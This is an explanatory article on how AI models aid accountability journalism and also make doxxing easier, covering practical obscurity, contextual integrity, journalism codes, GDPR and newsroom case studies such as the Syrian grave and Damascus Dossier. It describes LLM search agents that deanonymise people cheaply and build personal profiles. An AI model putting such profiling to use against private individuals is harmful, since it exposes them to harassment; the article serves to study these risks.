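# AI-assisted accountability research on governments and AI companies, and its use against individuals

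## Accountability research, doxxing and why AI brings them closer

Accountability research is the gathering of evidence on whether governments, companies and office-holders did what the law, their duties or their promises required. Journalists, auditors, watchdog groups and ordinary citizens all do it. Most of the work is reading material such as contracts, expense claims, court files, company registers, satellite images and old versions of web pages. AI models can now read this material in bulk and search for more, which makes the research much less work. They also make it easier to find and expose private individuals, which draws on many of the same records.

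AI models help with three tasks in particular. Open-source investigation uses publicly available material to establish what happened. Budget tracing follows public money to whoever received it. Commitment tracking compares what an institution promised with what it later did. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 44 studies of AI in investigative journalism, with examples related to all three tasks. New York Times reporters ran object detection on satellite images to find craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs in southern Gaza. Journalists matched government records against leaked documents and exposed procurement collusion in East African municipalities. Investigative journalists in Germany saw value in tools that register changes to web pages, which can help reveal when an institution has quietly edited a promise.

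Open-source investigation (OSINT) has a fairly settled definition. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, counts as open source information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes satellite images for sale and posts on a site where anyone may register. It excludes a private exchange with the author of a post, because the investigator is then soliciting information. Public access to information does not mean that anyone may use it for any purpose. Hacked and leaked files, for example, are technically open source once they are online, but law or ethics may still restrict their use.

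Doxxing means publishing identifying or locating information about a person without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. The word comes from "dropping documents", a form of revenge among hackers in the 1990s. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, sorts doxxing by what the victim loses. Deanonymising doxxing removes anonymity by attaching a name to a pseudonym. Targeting doxxing removes obscurity, typically by revealing a home address, and makes harassment in person easier. Delegitimising doxxing uses intimate details to destroy someone's credibility. Douglas's definition is broader than the one above because it includes newspapers that unmask pseudonymous figures, and it leaves open whether they were wrong to do so. Molas (2025), in *Doxing*, reviews continuing disagreements over the concept, its ethics and its legality.

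Accountability research and doxxing overlap much more in their methods than in their definitions. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), by a teacher of open-source reporting, warns that people can use OSINT tools to stalk, harass or impersonate someone, or to expose their intimate life.

### The people inside institutions

Accountability research has to examine individuals as well as institutions, because institutions act only through the people who sign contracts, own companies and make decisions. A reporter who suspects that a mayor steered work to a relative has to find out who the relative is.

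A case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1989 shows how quickly accountability research can lead to an individual. A Pennsylvania commission had described a family company as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts that it and a CBS correspondent sued in 1979 for the family's FBI criminal records. The FBI released the records of family members who had died, leaving only those of the last living brother in dispute.

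The journalists lost. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the man's record would reveal nothing directly about how the congressman had behaved or how the Defense Department had awarded its contracts. Under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public, the journalists might instead have asked the department for the contracts, or for any procedures it had for checking whether a contractor's officers had criminal records.

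That advice is sound up to a point, but a written procedure shows only what a department meant to do. To learn whether the check worked, somebody has to compare its result with an officer's actual record. Stevens had a clearer example in an earlier case, where the Court had backed a request for summaries of honour-code hearings at the Air Force Academy, with the cadets' names deleted. The summaries showed how the academy ran its disciplinary system, and the names would have added nothing to that. In any inquiry, one can ask whether the finding would still hold without a particular name.

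The answer depends on who is being investigated and what kind of fact the researcher is looking for. In the grid below, an office-holder is someone investigated for their conduct in an official or corporate role, and a private person is someone with no public role relevant to the inquiry.

| Target | Official conduct | Private life |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | How a military academy runs its disciplinary hearings | Employees' home addresses in an agency's payroll files |
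| Office-holder | Travel that local officials charged to public funds | A congressional candidate's old conviction for tax fraud |
| Private person | A cadet's name in the academy's hearing summaries | The home address of someone who posted an unpopular opinion |

Accountability research mostly concerns the official conduct of institutions and office-holders, while doxxing mostly concerns private life, whoever the target is. A political candidate's criminal conviction is harder to classify. Justice Harry Blackmun raised this example in 1989, when he agreed with the Supreme Court's result but distrusted the majority's blanket rule for criminal records. He thought a person who runs for Congress gives up any interest in hiding such a conviction.

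Douglas proposes that exposure may be justified if it reveals wrongdoing that the public has an interest in knowing about, but only to the extent necessary to reveal it. In Douglas's example, someone anonymously released documents on two Chinese local officials' research trips to the United States and Canada. The documents indicated that public money had paid for visits to tourist attractions, and an investigation followed. The expense records pass this test, but the officials' home addresses would have failed it because they are not evidence about the trips.

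### Practical obscurity

Any arrests or convictions of the surviving brother were public events that courts and police had recorded at the time, so the appeals court had rated his privacy interest in them as minimal at best. The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a vast difference between what someone might find through "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" and a computerised summary in a single place. It borrowed a phrase from the government's side, "practical obscurity", for the protection people have when facts about them are public but hard to find and combine.

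The FBI then held such summaries, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Forty-seven of the fifty states substantially restricted access to their own versions, even though the individual entries were public record. Stevens also reasoned that if the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed a statute to obtain them. The Court then ruled on the whole class of cases at once, holding that when a third party asks for a private citizen's rap sheet, the privacy interest is "at its apex" and the public interest that the statute serves is "at its nadir". The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, a guidance bulletin for federal agencies, therefore treats rap sheets as "categorically" exempt from release.

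The ruling governs what federal agencies release under one statute. It didn't stop anyone from collecting records by driving from courthouse to courthouse, and it gave nobody a general right to stay hard to find. Most people stayed obscure because finding their records took petrol, copying fees and weeks of work. The same obstacles have protected officials and contractors. A padded invoice in a box of ten thousand is as public as an old arrest record, and it goes unread for the same reason. Anything that makes searching easier exposes both, and a rule that kept all searching difficult would hide the invoice along with the arrest record.

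### Aggregation

Practical obscurity depends on how much effort it takes to find and gather information. Aggregation follows that effort, when someone combines separately harmless facts into a profile that reveals something new. Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest remarks at a party that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest warmly and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, although neither remark accuses anybody on its own.

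Governments have long matched records in the same way. In the 1980s, US officials could match a list of welfare recipients against the federal payroll to find people on both. Some observers celebrated the practice and others reviled it, and in 1988 Congress passed a law to regulate it. A journalist does the same thing when matching a list of contractors against a list of councillors' relatives.

With AI models, the inputs no longer need to be tidy lists. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the older term "mosaic effect" and gives the example of a researcher who carefully masks the personal details in an online post, but whose name can be recovered using another casual post and a published list of conference papers. The people who publish the pieces are often blameless. The editors of a university newsletter that congratulates scholarship winners, for example, can't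 know what a stranger will later combine with it.

### One address in two settings

If harmless facts can add up to a harmful one, classifying each fact as public or private does little to determine whether using them violates privacy. Nissenbaum's alternative is contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory does not favor secrecy over disclosure, because these norms can require either. For example, citizens expect officials not to know how they voted, but they expect to know how their representatives voted.

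Describing an information flow requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* defines the transmission principle as the condition governing the flow, such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion.

Home addresses are a good test case, partly because US laws differ on whether to disclose them. *Home Address Exemptions in State FOI Laws* (Gil, Smith and Badr, 2022) surveyed every US state's open-records law and found that specific exemptions were common for public employees, police, victims and minors, and that general privacy clauses often, but not always, kept home addresses from being released. US campaign-finance records, by contrast, can list a donor's name, home address, employer and occupation alongside the amount given, so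 that voters can see who pays for a campaign. Someone who dislikes a donor's politics could copy the address from those records onto a forum.

| Parameter | Campaign-finance record | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The campaign, through the election regulator | A hostile stranger |
| Recipient | Voters and reporters checking who funds candidates | Readers angry at the donor |
| Subject | The donor, as a funder of a campaign | The same person, as an enemy |
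| Information type | Home address | Home address |
| Transmission principle | The law requires disclosure | No consent and no legal duty |

The donor's address was already public, but the forum post changed everything else about the flow of that information. For Nissenbaum, a new flow that breaches a settled norm is presumed wrong, and is then assessed against the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The forum post does badly on all three, because it endangers the donor, frightens others out of taking part in politics, and tells voters nothing new about the candidate. If a reporter instead published an address because forty supposed donors shared it and it turned out to be an empty lot, most readers would find that flow surprising too, but it would serve the purpose of the disclosure law.

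Nissenbaum acknowledges that the presumption in favour of settled norms can protect practices that became settled because they suit the powerful. Officials who have never disclosed their expenses, for example, will describe non-disclosure as the norm.

How information is used is even harder to fit into the framework. Two people can download the same donor record from the same regulator under the same law, one to check a candidate's funding and the other to turn up at the donor's door. All five parameters may be the same when they download it. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter for use, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded. The Supreme Court took the opposite approach in 1989, holding that a requester's purpose has no bearing on access, so a file available to a reporter would also be available to a prospective landlord or lender. An AI assistant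 faces the same difficulty whatever its developer's privacy rules, because a user can omit the purpose or make one up.

### What cheap search changes

A search agent is a language model that runs its own web searches and reasons over the results across many steps. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a description of an unnamed person, looks for candidates, checks them against several sources and then either gives a name or abstains. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but following them up now costs less, at under three dollars for a personal profile in Chen and colleagues' tests. The effort required used to limit whom investigators looked into. An investigator who needs five hours per person would spend 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, on a list of a thousand people,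 and so will want a good reason for every name. At three dollars each, the whole list costs $3,000, and the investigator can include people without a particular reason to suspect them. The lower cost also lets a small newspaper go through a thousand council contracts that it could never have afforded to read.

When searches are easy to run, mistakes are easy to make too, and researchers measure them using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the names or flags a system gives that are correct. Recall is the share of all the true cases that the system finds. For example, if four of ten payments in a town's accounts are improper and a system flags five payments, including three of the improper ones, its precision is 60% (three of five) and its recall is 75% (three of four). Raising one measure usually lowers the other. Flagging all ten payments would raise recall to 100% but lower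 precision to 40%. Flagging only the surest case, if it was correct, would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 25%.

Precision also depends on how rare the true cases are. The system in the example wrongly flagged two of the six proper payments, or a third. If it checked 1,000 payments, four of them improper, at the same error rates it would catch three of the four and wrongly flag 332 of the 996 proper ones. Recall would still be 75%, but precision would fall below 1%. Lermen and colleagues similarly point out that when the person being sought is probably not among the candidates, any name the system offers is likely to be wrong. An auditor can check 335 flagged payments in a few weeks, and the 332 innocent payees need never hear about it. If the flags are people's names and someone posts the list unchecked, the innocent people on it have to clear their names in public.

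## What journalistic and open-source codes say about naming people

Professional investigators should check a list of names before anyone outside their organisation sees it, and several written codes set out what to check. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a US association, has had a code since 1926. In the UK, the Editors' Code of Practice covers newspapers and magazines under contract to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which rules on complaints. The Berkeley Protocol was written for investigators whose evidence may be used in court. Bellingcat, a collective of researchers and citizen journalists specialising in open-source investigation, publishes its own standards.

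In October 2026, members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved the first revision of its code in twelve years, with 93% in favour. The new text keeps the code's four principles: seek truth, minimise harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). Two clauses in the previous version, the *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), bear directly on naming people. They said journalists should recognise that legal access to information differs from an ethical justification for publishing it, and that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than people who seek power, influence or attention.

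### The public-interest test

*The Code in full*, from the UK's Editors' Code of Practice Committee, sets a more exact test. In force since January 2025, it gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home, health and correspondence. An editor who intrudes without consent must justify it and may cite the public interest. Examples include exposing crime or serious impropriety, protecting public health, and revealing that a person or organisation has failed to meet an obligation. Most accountability research fits that last example.

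To use the exception, editors must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and explain how they reached that decision at the time. Suppose a local paper learns that a council's planning chief approved new houses on land that the chief's spouse owns. Naming the spouse and the plot would reveal a conflict of interest, but printing the spouse's medical history, found in the same search, would reveal nothing about the approval. An editor who weighed both facts before publication and kept a note can explain the decision if the spouse complains.

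The test also applies to journalistic activity "taken with a view to publication", so an editor may have to defend a search that never produced a story. The accuracy clause has no public-interest exception, so an editor can't excuse carelessness about a name by saying the story was important.

Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) applies a similar test to material that people have already posted online. Researchers may use this material only if doing so serves an investigative purpose and is in the public interest. They then consider who could be harmed, what would happen if the information were wrong or outdated, and whether another approach would do less harm.

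The codes differ on how much it matters that a fact is already public. IPSO takes into account how far material is in the public domain, or soon will be. That works well for a fact that has been widely reported, but less well when someone compiles scattered public facts about a person. OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol tells investigators to consider people's reasonable expectations of privacy even when information is public, and warns that combining datasets can re-identify people in anonymised data.

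### How much to collect

Most newspaper ethics concerns what to print, whereas the Berkeley Protocol also limits what investigators gather. Under its principle of data minimisation, they should collect information only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose, and keep the amount proportionate. Under the Protocol, collecting items one by one is preferable to collecting in bulk, although bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. An investigator who monitors a social media account should record why.

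In PITG's essay, a teacher of open-source reporting argues that this is the wrong rule for journalists. Prosecutors have to protect a defendant's rights and keep their evidence admissible, while reporters answer to the public and work to deadlines. The teacher thinks reporters should ask whether a public post is relevant to the story, but need not ask whether collecting it infringes someone's rights.

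That was easier to accept when reporters had to spend their own time collecting information. A search agent can gather a person's jobs, relatives and old accounts before anyone has decided whether that person matters. The files can then leak, or a colleague can reuse them for another purpose. The essay itself points out that an open-source reporter may know a lot about someone who doesn't yet know the reporter exists. Formal retention schedules may be too much for a small newsroom, but it takes only a minute to write down a reason for looking someone up.

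The Protocol has one rule too strict for any newsroom to follow. Investigators should include personally identifiable information in their analysis only if the people involved consent and the information serves a direct investigative purpose. Read literally, this would let a suspected war criminal refuse to be named, even though the Protocol also explains how to gather evidence linking a commander to a crime. The rule makes sense for witnesses and victims, who are probably the people it was meant for.

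### Checking a name and asking for a reply

Naming the wrong person is the harm that careful work can most easily prevent. The Berkeley Protocol urges special caution when identifying people by their physical features, because untrained analysts make mistakes. It also asks investigators to test several hypotheses and to look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence that incriminates them. At Bellingcat, fellow researchers check each article before it is edited. PITG's essay advises treating any open-source finding as a lead until something else confirms it. Its example is an execution site that Bellingcat located in 2017, where satellite images showed what looked like bloodstains. A witness, or someone who had examined the ground, could have confirmed what the stains were.

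Asking the subject for a reply is another check. If a reporter has confused a contractor with someone of the same name, phoning that person is often the quickest way to find out. The 2014 SPJ code told journalists to diligently seek out the subjects of their coverage so that they could respond to allegations. Under Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices*, people and organisations accused of wrongdoing should get a reasonable time to respond, unless they can't be contacted, as with spies and drug lords, or have said they won't engage. The Editors' Code is weaker, providing a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies but no general right to hear about a story before it appears. The Berkeley Protocol relies instead on the courts, where prosecutors have to disclose relevant evidence to the defence.

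AI doesn't make contacting people much faster. A system can flag 335 payees in an afternoon, but contacting them all, at an hour each, would take more than eight working weeks. A newsroom that contacts people before naming them can therefore publish far fewer names than it can flag with AI.

### Relatives, bystanders and children

Under the Editors' Code, newspapers should not generally identify the relatives or friends of someone accused or convicted of a crime without their consent, unless those people are genuinely relevant to the story. Newspapers need to show an exceptional public interest to override the interests of a child under 16, and they can't use a parent's fame or position as the sole justification for publishing details of a child's private life. Bellingcat removes children from the images it uses, and sometimes replaces an embedded post with a screenshot so it can blur faces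 and delete names.

Publishing accurate information can still put bystanders at risk. Bellingcat gives the example of a video that a human rights activist in a conflict zone filmed at home. Researchers may be able to work out exactly where the camera was, and the location may help to prove what happened, but publishing it could also lead the authorities to the activist.

| Test | Society of Professional Journalists, 2014 text | Editors’ Code of Practice Committee | OHCHR | Bellingcat |
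|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Weigh the public's need for information against harm | Reasonable belief, explained as it stood at the time | A stated investigative purpose | Public interest and an investigative purpose |
| Proportionality | No undue intrusiveness | Intrusion proportionate to the public interest | Collect only what is necessary | Go no further than the evidence requires |
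| Minimising harm | Compassion for those affected | Respect for home, health and family life | Redact what puts people at risk | Consider vulnerable people before publishing |
| Verification | Verify before release | Take care over accuracy and correct errors promptly | Test several hypotheses | Peer review and fact-checking |
| Right of reply | Seek out subjects before publication | Reply to significant inaccuracies | Disclosure to the defence in criminal trials | Reasonable time to respond, with exceptions |
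| Bystanders and minors | Extra care with juveniles and victims of sex crimes | Strong limits on naming relatives and children | Protect witnesses, victims and their communities | Shield relatives and remove children from images |

### The journalism exemption in Article 85

In the European Union, data protection law also applies to naming people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see what an organisation holds about them, to object to it and, in some cases, to have it erased. Organisations that obtain someone's data from elsewhere usually have to tell that person. Without an exemption, a contractor under investigation could ask for a reporter's file before the story ran.

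Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression in its national law. For journalism, and for academic, artistic and literary expression, states must provide exemptions from most of the regulation's chapters where these are necessary to reconcile the two rights. The exemptions can cover the basic principles of data protection, people's rights over their data, and supervision by regulators, but not the chapter on remedies, liability and penalties. In practice, reporters rely on national laws, which differ. Austria, for example, at first limited its exemption to media companies and the people who worked for them.

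The GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading of "journalism". In a 2008 case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an activity can be journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The medium doesn't matter, the publisher need not be a media company, and the activity can make a profit. In 2019 the court considered the case of a Latvian man who had filmed police officers while he gave a statement at a police station and posted the video on YouTube. It held that this could count as journalism even though he wasn't a professional journalist, provided that his sole aim was to inform the public. The court added that not everything people post online about others counts as journalism.

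A blogger or non-profit group that investigates a mayor's expenses can therefore claim the exemption in principle. In 2014 the UK's data protection regulator accepted that Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, could rely on an earlier British version of the exemption when people connected with a mining company demanded the data the group held on them. Someone who compiles a profile of a neighbour to send to the neighbour's employer would struggle to claim it, because they are not informing the public.

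The 2008 case also shows the limits of the exemption. A Finnish company had published the taxable income of about 1.2 million people, using records that anyone could consult at a tax office. Finnish authorities banned publication on that scale, and the country's courts decided that printing the whole catalogue wasn't journalism. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate freedom of expression. These decisions gave practical obscurity some protection in Europe, even against a publisher.

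Under British law, publishers can use the exemption only if they reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest. In judging that, they must take into account any relevant code on a statutory list. The list includes the Editors' Code, so this voluntary code has some legal weight.

### What the codes add about AI

AI was a main reason for the SPJ revision. A committee member quoted in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America’s Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026) compared it with infomercials featuring journalists, which prompted the update in the 1990s, and social media, which prompted the one in the 2010s. Noveck's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026) reported that the draft had 967 words, only 73 more than the 2014 text. That left little room for rules about particular tools. Pew Research Center's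 *The Briefing* quotes a new line reminding journalists that "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". The 2014 code had already ruled out speed and format as excuses for inaccuracy, so the line mainly adds technology and fairness.

Bellingcat's more detailed rules bar staff and contributors from using generative tools to create article text, images or video for publication. They may sometimes use these tools for research, such as helping to work out where a photo was taken or finding patterns in a large dataset. They must tell their editors early, protect sensitive data and inform readers, and a human employee must verify every result. These rules mostly concern accuracy and openness. They don't distinguish between asking a model to locate a building and asking it to locate a person, so Bellingcat's general privacy rules have to make that distinction.

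The Editors' Code has no clause on AI, but its accuracy and privacy clauses apply to whatever a newspaper publishes, however the newspaper produced it. The Berkeley Protocol predates today's models but has demanding rules on automation. Investigators should record which tools and versions they used and what they entered, and either the users or the developers must be able to explain an automated process in court. A search agent can easily log every page it opened, but it is harder to explain why it chose one of two people with the same name.

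### Turning the clauses into instructions for a model

A current model would understand all of these codes if a developer put them in its instructions, but it would still lack many of the facts an editor uses to apply them.

| Rule | What the request or search results may show | What only the investigator may know |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the public interest | Whether the question concerns official conduct | The real purpose |
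| Be proportionate | How much the user wants to know about a person | What will appear in print, and which gentler methods have failed |
| Give private people more protection | The person's job and any public role | Confidential evidence that ties them to the story |
| Verify | Whether independent sources agree | Interviews and unpublished documents |
| Offer a right of reply | Statements that the subject has already made | Whether anyone has contacted the subject, and the answer |
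| Protect children and bystanders | Ages, family ties and the type of fact requested | Consent, and dangers that nobody has written about |

Suppose a user asks who owns the firm that won a town's road contract, whether the owner is related to the mayor, and where both of them live. The first two questions concern official conduct, and a model can answer them from company registers and news reports, with a warning if the match is uncertain. Home addresses usually add nothing, but they are evidence if the firm is registered at the mayor's house. The model could then report that the two addresses match without printing either.

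Users can lie about their purpose, so the model can't distinguish a reporter from the owner's violent former partner. Editors could lie to IPSO too, but IPSO knows which publisher it is dealing with, can compare the explanation with what the newspaper printed, and can make the newspaper publish a ruling against it. An assistant often has only a one-sentence explanation from a stranger, and nobody checks what the stranger does next.

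This matters most for the public-interest exception, which lets an editor override the other clauses. Without the exception, a model would refuse work that any newspaper would defend, but if it accepted every claim of public interest, it would help anyone who knew to make one. The protections for children and relatives are easier for a model to apply because they depend largely on who the person is and what the user wants to know.

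The Berkeley Protocol's collection rules apply best to an AI agent because they govern the search itself. An agent can keep to the stated question, record where each fact came from, and leave out people who turn out to be irrelevant. It can't obtain the subject's reply, but it can label a name as an unconfirmed lead and draft questions for a reporter to ask that person.

### People outside the codes

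Ethics codes are written for professionals, but much doxxing comes from anonymous users who have never read one. Even among professionals, the codes have limited force. SPJ's code is voluntary and doesn't define who is a journalist. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) puts the society's membership at just under 5,000. The code of Impress, another UK press regulator, extends to anyone acting in a journalistic capacity, but Impress has no power over someone who publishes on a forum under a pseudonym.

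In its *Intimidation in Public Life Review Update*, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee argued in its own defence that the regulated press should not have to answer for unregulated trolls. It said that changing the Editors' Code would restrict reporting without restraining the trolls, who require "direct action against them". Some governments have taken such action by passing laws against doxxing.

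Norms can also reach people who have never signed up to a journalism code, through the tools and data they use. Bellingcat shares its datasets with organisations on the condition that they build on the original purpose or pursue a new one that fits Bellingcat's goals, and that they don't sell the data. It once gave a legal group its collection of videos showing violence against journalists at Black Lives Matter protests, for a case about British exports of riot equipment. An AI assistant could leave home addresses out of its answers by default, and users of some company registers must say what a search is for before they can see the records.

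Such defaults can deter someone acting on an angry impulse, as a trip to the courthouse once did, but they won't stop a determined person, who can try another assistant or run a downloadable model without the restrictions. They also burden some users more than others. A large newspaper can vouch for its reporters and negotiate special access, while a blogger who qualifies as a journalist under Article 85 may be unable to prove it to an assistant.

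## How newsrooms use AI in open-source investigations

Newsrooms mostly use AI to find the pages worth reading, which reporters then read themselves. According to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, eight winners and finalists disclosed using AI in 2026, mainly to search large sets of documents faster. The Associated Press, for example, used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents on Chinese surveillance technology. New York Times reporters instead classified the Securities and Exchange Commission's cryptocurrency cases by hand first, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check their work.

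### The relocated grave in Syria

In October 2025, Reuters revealed that the government of Bashar al-Assad, who ruled Syria until December 2024, had secretly dug up a mass grave at Qutayfah, near Damascus, and trucked thousands of bodies to a military site in the desert near Dhumair. Part of the evidence came from documents of Assad's security forces. Reporters took tens of thousands of pictures of these documents, and Reuters journalist Allison Martell built AI tools to translate, index and search them, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), a summary of a journalism conference.

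Reporters found one colonel's name 73 times in the papers that came from an abandoned military police forensics office. His official job was budget manager for the military's medical services, and papers with his stamp tracked prisoners to one military hospital and then, after they died, to another. Those papers don't mention mass graves, according to Reuters' *Assad-era plot to hide thousands of Syria's dead* (2025), so other evidence was needed to link him to the graves.

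The conference summary credits the AI-assisted work with exposing the plan to move the bodies, but Reuters' own account gives much more weight to witnesses. A board member of the White Helmets, a group that helps find and excavate mass graves, passed on a tip about Dhumair. A mechanic who had repaired the trucks then led reporters to the site. Reuters spoke to 13 people with direct knowledge of the operation and compared their accounts with more than 500 satellite images, which showed trenches being reopened at Qutayfah as new ones appeared at Dhumair.

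Reporters also wanted physical evidence linking the two sites, but digging would have disturbed a possible crime scene. Reuters' *Forensic evidence points to Assad government's secret transfer of bodies across Syria* (2025) describes how a forensic geologist instead planned drone flights that produced nearly 5,000 photographs. Software joined these into images ten times sharper than the satellite pictures. The disturbed soil at Dhumair was redder and darker than the ground around it, as one would expect if subsoil from Qutayfah had been mixed in. A forensic archaeologist who had worked on the graves at Srebrenica reviewed the method for Reuters. He thought the satellite images were a good way to date the digging, but said only soil samples could scientifically confirm that the two sites were connected. Reuters published that caveat and also reported that it had found no written order from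 Assad, although two of its sources thought it inconceivable that he hadn't given one.

Witnesses, court testimony and stamped documents all implicated the colonel. Reuters named him and approached him through intermediaries, but he declined to comment. Several witnesses remained anonymous, and Reuters withheld the grave's exact location to keep intruders from tampering with the site. Reuters' *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens* reports that Syrian authorities have since opened a criminal investigation and plan to start exhumations in 2027.

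Files like these also name people who never held any power. SJAC (2025), a Syrian accountability group, published a 2012 memo with an Air Force Intelligence stamp that lists people accused of joining demonstrations. The group redacted most of their names first, but the memo still gives two men's jobs and the neighbourhood where two brothers lived, which might be enough for someone from the area to recognise them. A searchable index of the unredacted files would turn up those men as easily as it turned up the colonel.

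### Reading labels on photographs of the dead

The Damascus Dossier, published in December 2025, drew on another part of Assad's archive. The German broadcaster NDR obtained more than 134,000 records and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 24 media partners. The records included 33,000 photographs of more than 10,200 dead detainees. Most had a label with a detainee number, but few included a name.

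The Data and Research Center, which builds software for investigators, had to extract text from roughly 100,000 image files, many of them duplicates, without having people look at every one. It describes the work in *The Damascus Dossier*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network republished. One program collected dates from the files and folder names. Another looked for a label's white rectangle and cropped it out, and a third read the Arabic text. No data could leave the team's machines, so the developers ruled out commercial AI services.

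At first, the text recognition software read prisoner numbers badly. When a character could be either a letter or a digit, it chose whichever made a familiar word, which is useful for most other writing. Accuracy improved greatly after the developers turned this feature off. Reviewers then saw each cropped label beside the extracted text, which they could correct, and opened the full photograph only when they needed to.

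ICIJ relied entirely on people to describe the bodies in the photographs. According to its *Inside the Damascus Dossier*, the team chose 540 photographs at random, and twelve journalists recorded what they saw using a questionnaire designed with a forensic expert. A second journalist reviewed each photograph, and a third check settled any disagreements. Nearly three-quarters of the bodies showed signs of starvation. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points at the 98% confidence level ICIJ reports.

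Journalists also extracted more than 1,500 names from the photographs, death records and arrest reports: 454 people who had died in detention and 1,099 who had been arrested. Arabic-speaking reporters checked the results, since an error could mislead a family about whether a relative had died. NDR gave the lists to the UN body for missing people in Syria and to three groups that work with victims, which can compare the names with what relatives already know more easily than a newsroom can.

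### From hidden deaths to named suspects

ICIJ had used machine learning in 2018 on a larger collection, obtained through freedom of information requests, not a leak, for its Implant Files investigation of medical devices. GIJN's *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power* explains that manufacturers had filed some deaths as malfunctions or injuries, even though the attached reports contained phrases such as "the patient expired". ICIJ trained algorithms to recognise such language across more than eight million records. This led reporters to over 2,100 deaths that the official categories had hidden, and they fact-checked the results. The finding was about how companies had classified deaths, so it did not depend on patients' names.

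Other investigations need to identify individuals. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution used machine learning to narrow more than 100,000 regulatory documents to about 6,000 that probably described sexual misconduct by doctors, according to CNTI. A newspaper that accused a doctor based on a wrongly flagged document, without reading it first, could end that doctor's career.

In 2026, The New York Times used language models on the US Justice Department's files about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. The release contained roughly three million pages and 200,000 images and videos. Reporters could ask an AI agent any question, and it searched the files, took account of what the newspaper already knew and returned leads with citations, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. The newspaper trains reporters to treat such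 output as leads, and they check every quotation or finding against the original before publication.

The citations let a reporter quickly check whether the agent has misread a page, but they are less help in working out what the page means. Files from a criminal investigation contain the names of victims, witnesses, employees and people who once received an email, so an agent can correctly report that a name appears forty times and still give readers a false impression of guilt. Someone has to read those mentions to find out why the person is named.

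The Times used the same toolkit to search for the creator of Bitcoin, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. AI analysis of hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts found writing habits that pointed to a single suspect, and journalists checked the analysis against the posts. Such a check can confirm how the suspect wrote, but it can't rule out that someone outside the archive wrote the same way. The public may have an interest in knowing who created a major currency, but the unmasking would still be doxxing under Douglas's broad definition.

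Reporters also build profiles of people whose names are already public. A Reuters team that won a 2026 Pulitzer Prize included a student who used Google Pinpoint, a document-analysis tool, to extract names and roles from thousands of pages of court filings about the attack on the US Capitol. USC Annenberg (2026) describes how he built a database of the federal prosecutors involved and added details from LinkedIn, press releases and social media. Prosecutors are public officials whose work on these cases is a proper subject for reporters, but someone they had convicted could use the same database to seek revenge.

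### Chatbots and photographs

Open-source investigators also check whether a photograph shows what someone claims. Chatbots have a poorer record at this than at searching documents, though that record has changed quickly. When Bellingcat tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard in 2023, Bing imitated the strategies investigators use to identify where images were taken but couldn't locate any on its own.

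By June 2025, some AI models were better than Google Lens, a standard tool for the job, at identifying where a photograph was taken. Bellingcat ran 500 tests that month using its own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports a second round that August, which used 20 of the original 25 photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode scored highest, and was the only model to recognise the Dutch town of Noordwijk from a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 placed that photograph in France. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, but investigators couldn't go back to the older model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Most of the 24 models invented something at least once.

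The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on a harder task the same month. It gave them ten real photographs by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) had the location, date and photographer all correct, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter. Every model called at least one of the photographs AI-generated.

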